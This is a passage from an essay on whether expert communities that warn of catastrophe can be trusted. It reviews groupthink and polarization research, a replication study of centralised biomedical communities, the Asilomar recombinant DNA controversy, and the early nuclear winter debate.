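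The rescue attempts show that careful groups can also fail. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, quote Tetlock and colleagues as observing that the policymakers in both cases had shown far more vigilance than groupthink, but that the results were still disappointing and embarrassing. Luck and execution also affect how a decision turns out, but the quality of the process seems to matter on average. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that American decisions with more procedural defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and to increase international conflict more.

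Hindsight may have affected all these studies. The historians who described the meetings knew how the decisions had turned out, and a writer explaining a fiasco has more reason to dwell on an ignored memorandum than one explaining a success. Reanalysing their books with better statistics can't remove that bias.

### Friends and strangers in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid hindsight by forming the groups themselves and observing the results. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave groups of four a case about a school in crisis. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers trained their leaders to be either open or directive. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but friendship had no effect. In 1985 Carrie Leana compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together for 15 weeks, asking each group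 to decide whom a business should lay off. Contrary to the theory, the students who knew one another shared more information.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues reviewed these and four other experiments in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). None had shown that the conditions for groupthink made decisions worse, and cohesion had generally made no difference. They suspected that the experiments had been too mild. A made-up business crisis has few personal consequences for a student, and a few friends in a laboratory may not think of themselves as a group.

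For their own experiment, they divided 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three. Each group had to advise a factory where work kept piling up at the station of an ageing employee called Joe. To create cohesion, the experimenters gave half the groups a name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, and had the members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. The experimenters also threatened half of the groups with embarrassment. With a camera in the room, they told these students that tapes of groups that worked together badly would be used for training on campus and in companies. The other groups heard only that they were trying out a new case.

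Two coders scored each group's solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the facts of the case ruled out, scored 1. Moving Joe to another job scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7. The average scores were as follows.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| No group identity | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| Group identity | 3.4 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups did badly under threat, as Janis would have predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat did just as badly, perhaps because their members had little reason to try. Both scored significantly lower than threatened groups without cohesion. They also scored lower than cohesive groups without a threat, but that difference could have been due to chance. So the experiment does not support a general claim that cohesive groups decide badly, since cohesion seemed to hurt groups under threat but help those that weren't.

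The students' reports did not fit the theory well. Members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising disagreements, and the cohesive groups under threat did not report the most symptoms of groupthink. The symptoms may have been absent, or members may not have noticed them. Janis had observed that a group can let a dissenter raise minor objections and then believe that it tolerates dissent. Outsiders should be cautious when a community cites its lively internal debates as proof of open-mindedness, since the participants may never question its central assumption.

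Turner and colleagues suggested that groupthink is a way for members to protect a favourable image of their group. To test this, they ran another experiment with 123 students, all in cohesive groups. Some of the threatened groups worked while music was playing, which the experimenters said would probably harm their performance, though it had made no difference in a pretest. The groups that had this excuse for failure made better decisions than the threatened groups that didn't, apparently because they had less need to defend themselves.

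If the same thing happens in expert communities, public ridicule could make a close community reason worse. A scientist whose colleagues have just been called cranks may find it harder to admit that one of the critics has a point. This is a large extrapolation from students solving a factory problem for a class assignment, but it is a reason to ask a community hard questions without humiliating it first.

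Esser also discusses a 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, who combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between group cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data suggested that cohesion might harm decisions when it came from personal liking, rather than commitment to the task or pride in the group, and when the group was large. Friendship may therefore harm decisions more in some communities than the average result suggests.

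Researchers have rarely tested insulation in the laboratory. Esser found only one study that did, by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari in 1986. Insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis would have expected, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which contradicts his theory. The effect of leadership has much better support. In four of the five leadership studies Esser reviewed, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders considered fewer solutions, shared less information or censored themselves more. The fifth had mixed results.

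### How much of the theory survives

Researchers disagree about how much evidence would confirm or refute groupthink. Aldag and Fuller argue that a study supports the theory only if all the conditions and symptoms occur together. Esser thinks groupthink is more like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise even if some symptoms are missing. The looser standard suits real groups, which are messy, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Aldag and Fuller discuss an example, a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The researchers found twice as many statements in the official report that pointed to groupthink as statements that pointed away from it. But they had no comparison group, and conceded that any theory of bad decision-making might have predicted many of the same defects.

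Later tests have mostly counted against the full theory. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing experiment. According to another article called *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), the results supported two of them and significantly contradicted seven. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Esser, who had run some of the early experiments, thought in 1998 that it was too soon to judge the theory. Aldag, who has criticized the theory for three decades, thinks people believe it because it makes a good story.

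Aldag also complains that people now use "groupthink" for any group process that comes before a bad outcome. Used that way, the term can't explain a group's bad decision, because calling the decision bad already implies groupthink. The term also makes it easy to dismiss people one disagrees with. Aldag lists the Salem witch trials, Brexit and climate science among the many things writers have attributed to groupthink. A minister who hears that a community suffers from it should ask whether its members have done something specific, such as punishing a dissenter or refusing to consult a qualified critic.

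Choi and Kim tested parts of groupthink theory outside the laboratory. They surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis their team had faced in the past year. The symptoms fell into two clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship, and teams with more of these symptoms reported more defects in their decision-making. The second, which Choi and Kim called group identity, was the illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and belief in the group's morality. Teams with a stronger group identity reported better results, with a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

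Choi and Kim found that teams that communicated and exchanged resources with people outside the team reported handling their crises better, with a correlation of 0.56. For communication and use of resources within the team, the correlation was only 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 30. Outsiders may have helped by correcting mistakes, but they may also have helped just by supplying materials or support. The employees rated their own success, so a team that had handled its crisis well might have remembered itself as more united than it was. The study also left out mindguards and stereotypes of outsiders, the two groupthink symptoms most related to insulation.

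The evidence that friendship leads a group into error is therefore weak. The evidence that insulation does so is somewhat stronger, because the historical studies and the survey agree, but none of them convincingly isolates its effect. If the minister learns that members of a community share houses and holidays, she should count their agreement as fewer independent opinions, but she has little reason to think their conclusions are wrong. She has more reason to worry if she learns that they reached those conclusions without consulting outsiders who know the relevant science.

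### Like-minded people in discussion

Groups can also move away from the truth even when no one silences dissenters. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up further in that direction than they began, which is called group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie demonstrated this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) with 63 Colorado citizens. Five groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants first recorded their opinions privately on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed these issues and tried to reach a consensus, and its members filled in the same forms privately again.

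The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and the members of each group came to agree with one another more. Since the two cities moved apart, discussion can have brought at most one of them closer to the right answer on any question that has one. Yet people in both cities would have left with more of their neighbours agreeing with them, and they probably took this as a sign that they were right.

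The participants' private answers changed as well, so they were not just trying to please the group. People can polarize even if everyone reasons sensibly. Imagine six people who all suspect that a technology is dangerous. Each knows two arguments for the danger that the others haven't heard, and they all know the same single argument against it. After they talk, each of them knows twelve arguments for the danger and still only one against. Each has good reason to become more confident, but the group has no argument that one of its members didn't already know. An outsider might have supplied six arguments on the other side.

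The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) argues that separation from outsiders lets this process continue, because a group that discredits outsiders' views hears nothing to interrupt it. This is the echo chamber that Nguyen describes, and it would make a community more confident the longer it talked. Anyone surveying such a community should ask members for their estimates before they confer, or at least find out what they believed when they joined, because a rising average could be due to either new evidence or years of conversation.

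Experts may be less prone to this than citizens discussing politics, because evidence can sometimes show them that they are wrong. An engineer whose colleagues talk her into a bad design may find out when the bridge cracks. No experiment could have corrected the citizens of Boulder on civil unions, which are largely a question of values. A community that studies an unprecedented catastrophe may be closer to the citizens' position, because it has no past cases to check its predictions against.

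### Scientific claims that robots could check

Testing whether closed scientific communities are wrong more often requires many claims from different kinds of communities and a way to check them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found both in biomedicine. They took a database of published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene, and checked them against automated experiments in which robots had applied thousands of chemicals to human cells and recorded how the genes responded. The experimental results had not passed through journals or been filtered by a research community to fit its expectations.

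The two sources had 51,292 claims in common. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction, so a claim that a drug increases a gene's activity passed if activity rose at all. Random matching would have produced agreement about 50 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 55.6 per cent, rising to 60.4 per cent for effects that were consistent across the experimental conditions. A drug can act differently in different cells or at different doses, so these low rates do not mean that almost half the original experiments were wrong.

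When two papers on the same claim shared at least one author, they reported the same direction of effect 98.9 per cent of the time (2,486 of 2,514 pairs). Papers by entirely separate teams did so 88.9 per cent of the time (18,527 of 20,846 pairs), which means separate teams contradicted each other about ten times as often. Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since a laboratory that repeats its own experiment will use the same cells and doses. But a reader who counts the papers would see a stronger consensus on the claims that had received less independent checking.

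Danchev and colleagues then examined whether independence predicted replication. They included only the 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were consistent across conditions. These claims came from 1,282 articles, which contained 6,272 findings in their favour and 339 against. They scored each claim for social independence, from near 0 if the papers about it shared all their authors to near 1 if they shared none. Similar scores measured how much the papers differed in their methods and in the earlier work they cited.

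Claims with more independent support replicated more often. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims with the highest social independence score as for those with the lowest (odds ratio 6.31, 95 per cent confidence interval 4.07 to 9.79). Odds are different from probabilities. If half of the least independent claims had replicated, for example, this odds ratio would imply a rate of about 86 per cent for the most independent ones. The odds ratio was almost the same for using different methods (6.30) and was 5.53 for drawing on different earlier work.

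They also measured centralisation, the extent to which a few scientists had written most of the papers about a claim. Claims from centralised communities replicated less often. A claim with wide support in the literature, but studied only by a centralised community, had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for the effective number of experts.

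When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of support in the literature accounted for most of the effect of the other measures. Scientists who work together also tend to use the same methods and read the same papers, so it is hard to tell which of these habits leads to worse conclusions.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that independence made the claims more reliable. Other laboratories can reproduce a strong, real effect more easily, and they may be more likely to publish on it once they have. True claims would then attract independent support, rather than independent support making claims more reliable. This difference is crucial for a funder deciding how to organise research, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which claims to believe, because independent support would be a good sign either way.

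Early support from a claim's original authors may also discourage outsiders. Among 295 widely supported claims, those first confirmed by a paper that shared authors with the original later had much more centralised communities than those first confirmed by a separate team. Danchev and colleagues call this result exploratory. It is consistent with outsiders leaving a topic to the group that already seems to own it, but some topics may simply need equipment or skills that few laboratories have.

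*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020), a follow-up, used software to extract claims that one gene affects another from the abstracts of roughly 200,000 articles, and again compared them with the automated experiments. Claims were more often correct when more separate communities had studied them, and more often wrong when their support came mostly from one or a few communities. Neither the prestige of the journal nor that of the scientists' institutions helped predict which claims were correct, though the earlier study had found that claims in prominent journals replicated somewhat more often.

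In the follow-up, the number of published claims about closely related genes best predicted whether a claim was correct. Belikov and colleagues suggest that results on related genes can guide researchers toward the right answer, and that competitors studying those genes give them a reason to be careful. If so, a community needs both independent members and enough people working on related questions to notice its mistakes, and a small field that studies a neglected danger may lack both.

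The follow-up is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because it shares two of its three authors with the original study and relies on the same programme of automated experiments. An error in that programme could affect both. By the research's own standard, the result would be more credible if a separate team found it with different data.

It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to warnings of catastrophe. Biologists who doubt a claim about a drug can repeat the experiment, and Danchev and colleagues could judge thousands of such claims because robots had in effect repeated the experiments. Researchers cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, but separate teams can test some of the steps in a warning, such as whether a laboratory bacterium survives in the human gut or how much smoke rises from a burning city. For steps they cannot test, the teams can only compare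 their arguments and models.

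## What happened when biologists judged the risks of recombinant DNA themselves?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA whenever it divides. In the early 1970s the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some of the DNA that biologists wanted to study came from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Molecular biologists themselves warned that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer. By the end of the decade, many of them had withdrawn the warning.

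### From a planned experiment to a voluntary pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg at first dismissed the objection, but then discussed it with friends and colleagues and gave up that part of the work (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

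The wider alarm began in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources, and two researchers asked the chairs to add a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after discussing them for about half an hour, the participants voted to publish a request that the National Academy of Sciences study the problem. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for one day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

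Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) is the best-documented account of these events. Fredrickson also took part in what followed, since he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981 and established its rules for the new technique.

Berg and his colleagues had no evidence of harm and argued only that nobody could yet rule it out. Their agreement therefore showed that experts did not know how large the risk was, not that it was large. But they were asking themselves to stop promising work, which made their concern more believable than a warning that required no sacrifice. Their motives were still mixed. By one account that Fredrickson cites, the geneticist Stanley Cohen signed after learning that Berg's committee had included no specialists in plasmids, the small rings of DNA that he studied.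 Cohen worried that the committee would restrict his field and spare others.

### Who went to Asilomar

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg took suggestions but made the final choice of guests, whom Fredrickson describes as molecular biology's elite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers also came, and alarmed the scientists by talking about liability and government regulation. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

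Few participants knew much about infectious disease. When one working group proposed an elaborate set of precautions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection, later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, wished that ecologists with a global point of view had been there.

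Political critics were also absent. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely by themselves. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg seems to have invited one of its signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come. Another member of the group, Jonathan King, said that having one left-winger among 150 people would have been a set-up.

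The organisers stayed up through the last night writing a statement, and put it to the meeting the next morning with a deadline of noon. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, but not all the others were convinced. Anderson voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider the issues and felt unable to reject it outright. An outsider who heard that some 150 leading scientists had agreed almost unanimously would have overestimated how many had reached a considered judgement.

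Dissent inside the meeting had some effect. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, disagreed with the other members of the working group on animal viruses, who thought most experiments could go ahead under existing safety rules. He wrote a one-man minority report calling for specially weakened carriers for the viral DNA. A day later the group issued a unanimous report that endorsed weakened carriers for experiments that put viral DNA into bacteria.

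The final statement allowed most research to resume with precautions, and an NIH committee adopted it as interim policy the next day. NIH released full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and relied on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. Asilomar became a model for other fields, and *The Asilomar Conference* examines it for lessons about preparing for AI risks.

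### What stayed off the agenda

The conference's published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), deals with how to do the work at minimal risk to laboratory workers, the public, and animals and plants. This was a manageable question for the participants, but others had wanted to ask different ones. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such experiments at all, though Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards.

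The ethical debate extended beyond scientists. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Americans were already arguing about cloning and embryo research, and many saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings. Experiments on gut bacteria could not have answered that worry. Even the question of safety involved values. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that the people who died might have no connection to the research.

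The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons from the discussion. In his opening remarks, the virologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with this. The working group on plasmids had proposed a statement urging an international treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left it out, and Berg offered a milder sentence about experiments too dangerous for the containment then available.

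Commercial use also received little attention, though Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's splicing method in November 1974, three months before the conference. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Shortly after NIH released its guidelines, Stanford asked the agency to review the rules on patenting such inventions, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records.

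### Cambridge asks its own citizens

The first serious check by outsiders came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. The council held two crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 containment levels. They also voted to create an Experimentation Review Board.

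James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose its members and explained his reasoning in a report for the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were divided and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

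So Sullivan appointed residents from different parts of the city, including a structural engineer, a nurse and social worker, a former mayor who ran a business, and a nun who helped run a hospital. The city's health commissioner chaired the citizens' board. One member was a physician certified in infectious diseases, so the board had some of the expertise that Anderson had found lacking at Asilomar.

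The board could hire consultants and demand laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, so it did not settle the wider ethical or military questions. In November it heard scientists debate the hazards.

In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions. The council ratified the recommendations the next month, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city required specific safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. Technicians would be among the first harmed by an accident, and they had less to gain from a discovery than the scientists who employed them.

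George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald, a leading opponent of the research, praised its "sober judgement". The two disagreed about the size of the danger, but praise from both sides suggests that intelligent outsiders could learn enough in a few months to question experts competently. The board allowed the research but added to its rules, a verdict that the experts' own interests can't easily explain.

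### How biologists tested the danger

Most of the experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and kept in laboratories ever since. Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. The working group on plasmids had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on this.

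They returned to the question in June 1977 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease took a much larger part. The participants concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. A dangerous gut bacterium needs many traits that K-12 lacks, such as the ability to establish itself in the intestine, and one inserted gene would not supply them. This did not establish that recombinant DNA was safe, because K-12 might still pass a gene to a hardier bacterium before dying out. Participants disagreed about how well they had answered that worry.

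By that autumn some of the scientists who had called for the pause were describing their fears as exaggerated and opposing new legislation. They pointed out that more than 250 investigations had produced no sign of harm. This was reassuring, but less than it may sound. If each investigation had a 1.2 per cent chance of causing visible harm, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 250. And a cancer that began in 1975 might take decades to appear.

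Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, ran the most direct test. They used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Their team inserted polyoma DNA into weakened E. coli K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. If the bacteria released working viral DNA, the mice should become infected.

For comparison, the team also tested the viral DNA without bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting between 0.0001 and 0.001 micrograms infected about half of the mice, but mice that ate microgram quantities, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. Eating was the more relevant route because the feared accident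 involved bacteria in the gut.

The team published the results for the bacteria in *Science* in 1979. Mice did not become infected when they swallowed the living bacteria or were injected with bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid. Some purified recombinant DNA infected mice when injected, but much less efficiently than the virus did. For this virus and these bacteria, splicing seemed to have made the viral DNA less dangerous.

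Other results were less comforting. Israel, Simmons and colleagues (1979), in *Interrupting the Early Region of Polyoma Virus DNA Enhances Tumorigenicity*, found that cutting the viral DNA in one region made it markedly more likely to cause tumours in young hamsters. *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region is oncogenic* reports that plasmid DNA containing only part of the virus caused tumours in newborn hamsters. A test for infection could miss this danger, because a fragment may cause a tumour without being able to produce new virus. But these experiments used purified DNA in newborn hamsters, which is very different from bacteria in a healthy adult's gut.

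### Evidence or interests?

NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, when it eased the requirements for K-12. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to broadly exempt experiments with the strain. Some scientists protested, citing the tumour results and a finding by Stuart Levy that supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than expected. By the early 1980s NIH had removed nearly all the controls.

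Many participants explain this reversal by saying that they had feared something unknown, studied it and found it harmless. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, the historian Susan Wright (2016) argues that the influence of governments, companies, scientists and other interested groups settled the issue, rather than the resolution of the technical problems. In her account, the people who controlled the discussion wanted the research to go ahead, so they concentrated on hazards they could dismiss.

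Her most striking evidence is the transcript of an August 1976 NIH meeting where virologists planned the polyoma experiment. A critical column in Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes from it. One participant acknowledged that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. The virologists chose weakened bacteria instead, a choice another participant described as "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

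This choice limits what we can conclude from the experiment. If only vigorous bacteria that thrive in the gut were dangerous, weakened bacteria would have left the mice healthy anyway, so the negative result is hardly evidence against that danger. It is much stronger evidence against danger from weakened K-12, the strain laboratories were supposed to use. NIH could use the result to defend easier rules for K-12, but not to claim that gene-splicing was safe in general.

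The column also wrongly claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. Rowe and Martin's team published the finding about cut DNA in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 1979. Scientists trying to hide the hazard would probably not have reported that they could make the viral DNA more likely to cause tumours.

The dates fit both readings but favour Wright's more. Prominent biologists had changed their minds by the autumn of 1977, and NIH eased its rules at the end of 1978. The polyoma papers came out in 1979, so the published experiment can't have caused the change of opinion. Falmouth could have, but much of the case for K-12's safety had already been available at Asilomar. By 1977, infection specialists were taking part and people had had time to think. The incentives had also changed, because companies were forming and Congress was considering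 laws that the scientists disliked.

Britain offers a partial comparison, because its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included trade union representatives for laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then moved in the same direction. This could mean that the broader committee found the evidence convincing, or that fear of losing the industry to America overcame the unions' doubts.

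The evidence supports the participants' conclusion about the original fear. The K-12 strain was unlikely to cause an epidemic, and decades of experiments have passed without the feared cancers. Fredrickson argues that this later record should not count in judging Asilomar, because nobody there could have known it. That is fair to the participants, but the record still matters for whether their conclusion was true. Wright is more persuasive about how the question narrowed from everything people might do with recombinant DNA to what one weak strain might do by accident.

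### Who should have been in the room

In 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting prompted historians and scientists to re-examine its guest list. Cobb examines three absences, including those of Francis Crick and the immunologist Niels Jerne. Crick, who discovered DNA's structure with Watson, avoided political questions and would probably have added little. Jerne joined the organising committee but took no part and missed the meeting, apparently because of illness. He disliked restrictions on research and might have made agreement harder to reach.

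The third was Meselson, whose absence Cobb considers more serious. He had isolated an early DNA-cutting enzyme, so he understood the science, and he had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon America's biological weapons programme in 1969. Cobb found no sign in the archives that anyone had considered inviting him. The scientists at Asilomar debated accidents, unaware that the Soviet Union had already begun using recombinant DNA to develop weapons.

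The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the two events together and notes that individual scientists organised the conference and nation states the treaty. The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 included biological weapons in the programme and invited scholars from outside the natural sciences.

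A broader guest list might have weakened the warning as well as strengthened it. Ecologists, ethicists and weapons experts might have raised dangers the biologists overlooked, but more specialists in infection would probably have calmed the fear of a cancer epidemic two years sooner. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board and wrote a history of the controversy, suggested seeking nominations from health and environmental organisations. He conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

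The same small profession issued both the alarm and the all-clear, but outsiders had reason to want more support for the all-clear from people with less at stake. The alarm interrupted the biologists' own work, whereas the all-clear let them continue and gave some of them the prospect of a fortune. The all-clear on K-12 had some of this support, from infection specialists and from Anderson, who had little respect for the conference. The controls were lifted even though nobody had given an all-clear on weapons.

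## How did the nuclear winter claim fare when others checked it?

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the Earth and ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Five American scientists brought it to public attention in 1983. Biologists could test some of their fears about recombinant DNA by feeding bacteria to mice, but nobody can run a nuclear war as an experiment, so outsiders could check this warning only by redoing the calculations and questioning their inputs.

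The warning depends on a chain of events. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires give off sooty smoke. Rain soon washes out smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere. But soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift it above the rain clouds, where it can remain for years. It shades the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail. Nuclear winter would not occur if too little burned, the smoke contained too little soot, or the smoke never rose above the rain clouds.

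### What the five scientists calculated

The idea began with two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, whom the Swedish journal *Ambio* had invited to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarise their 1982 paper in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Crutzen and Birks estimated that wildfires would put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere and cut midday summer sunlight by a factor of between 2 and 150. They did not work out how cold it would get.

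Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science* in 1983. Some of them had studied a 1971 dust storm on Mars that warmed the planet's air and cooled its surface. The paper covered wars of between 100 and 25,000 megatons, where a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. In its baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, most of it from cities. Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal, and temperatures in the middle of the continents dropped by about 35°C, to roughly −23°C.

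The most surprising case was a war of 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, with every weapon exploding over a city. The group calculated that the cold and dark would be almost as severe as in the baseline. If so, even a small nuclear war could cause a global disaster. Twenty scientists, mostly biologists and ecologists, published a companion paper in the same issue of *Science* and concluded that they could not exclude human extinction.

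The climate model behind these temperatures was very simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air. As Physics Today explained in 1985, the group assumed that the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The model also left out the seasons, the difference between day and night, and the oceans, whose stored heat would keep nearby land warmer. The group called its results "necessarily imprecise" but thought the most likely effects were serious.

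### A closed review and a public launch

The group had its work reviewed before announcing it. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an article for Foreign Affairs, that almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a special conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 22–26 April 1983. He announced the findings to the public on 30 October in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. A two-day conference in Washington began the next day. *Science* published the group's paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the Parade article.

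In that article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Sagan told readers that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results and seemed to agree on the overall conclusion. He did not say who had chosen these scientists or how. If the organisers had mostly invited people who already found the idea plausible, some of the agreement would have been a selection effect. Parade's readers had no way to find out whether this had happened and no published paper to consult.

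Specialists were in a better position, because drafts had been circulating since the spring and several groups were already checking them. Sagan also sought out people who disagreed with him about nuclear weapons. In the Foreign Affairs article, he thanks the physicist Edward Teller and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, both firm supporters of a strong nuclear arsenal, among those who had discussed it with him or reviewed a draft. This does not mean they endorsed it, and Teller became one of the theory's best-known critics.

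Critics also objected to how the group publicised its findings. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, portrays the launch as a paid publicity campaign that ran ahead of the science. It quotes someone called Porter, who thought the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983 had helped, because reporters came back with little to write about and "our story formed a kind of logical focus". The quotation shows that people were working to get coverage but not who paid them, so the charge of a paid campaign should be treated as a critic's allegation. Even if true, it would have no bearing on whether the group's soot estimates were correct.

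The timing is a better reason for criticism, because the claim became famous before most scientists could read the evidence. Sagan wrote in Foreign Affairs that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims. In the same article, he used the findings to argue for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size. This gave opponents of the cuts a reason to distrust the science and supporters a reason to accept it too quickly.

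### The critics' case and Sagan's reply

Teller had helped found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. The historian Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know whether a nuclear war would cool the climate, but he conceded in an article in *Nature* that nobody had excluded the possibility of nuclear winter.

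Sagan accepted that the group might have left something out and that the real effects could be milder. But he argued that scientists had usually underestimated nuclear weapons. A hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 was about twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout reached an inhabited atoll more than 200 kilometres away. Scientists also did not notice until the 1970s that large explosions could damage the ozone layer. With billions of lives at stake, Sagan questioned whether it was cautious to assume that the results would be better than calculated.

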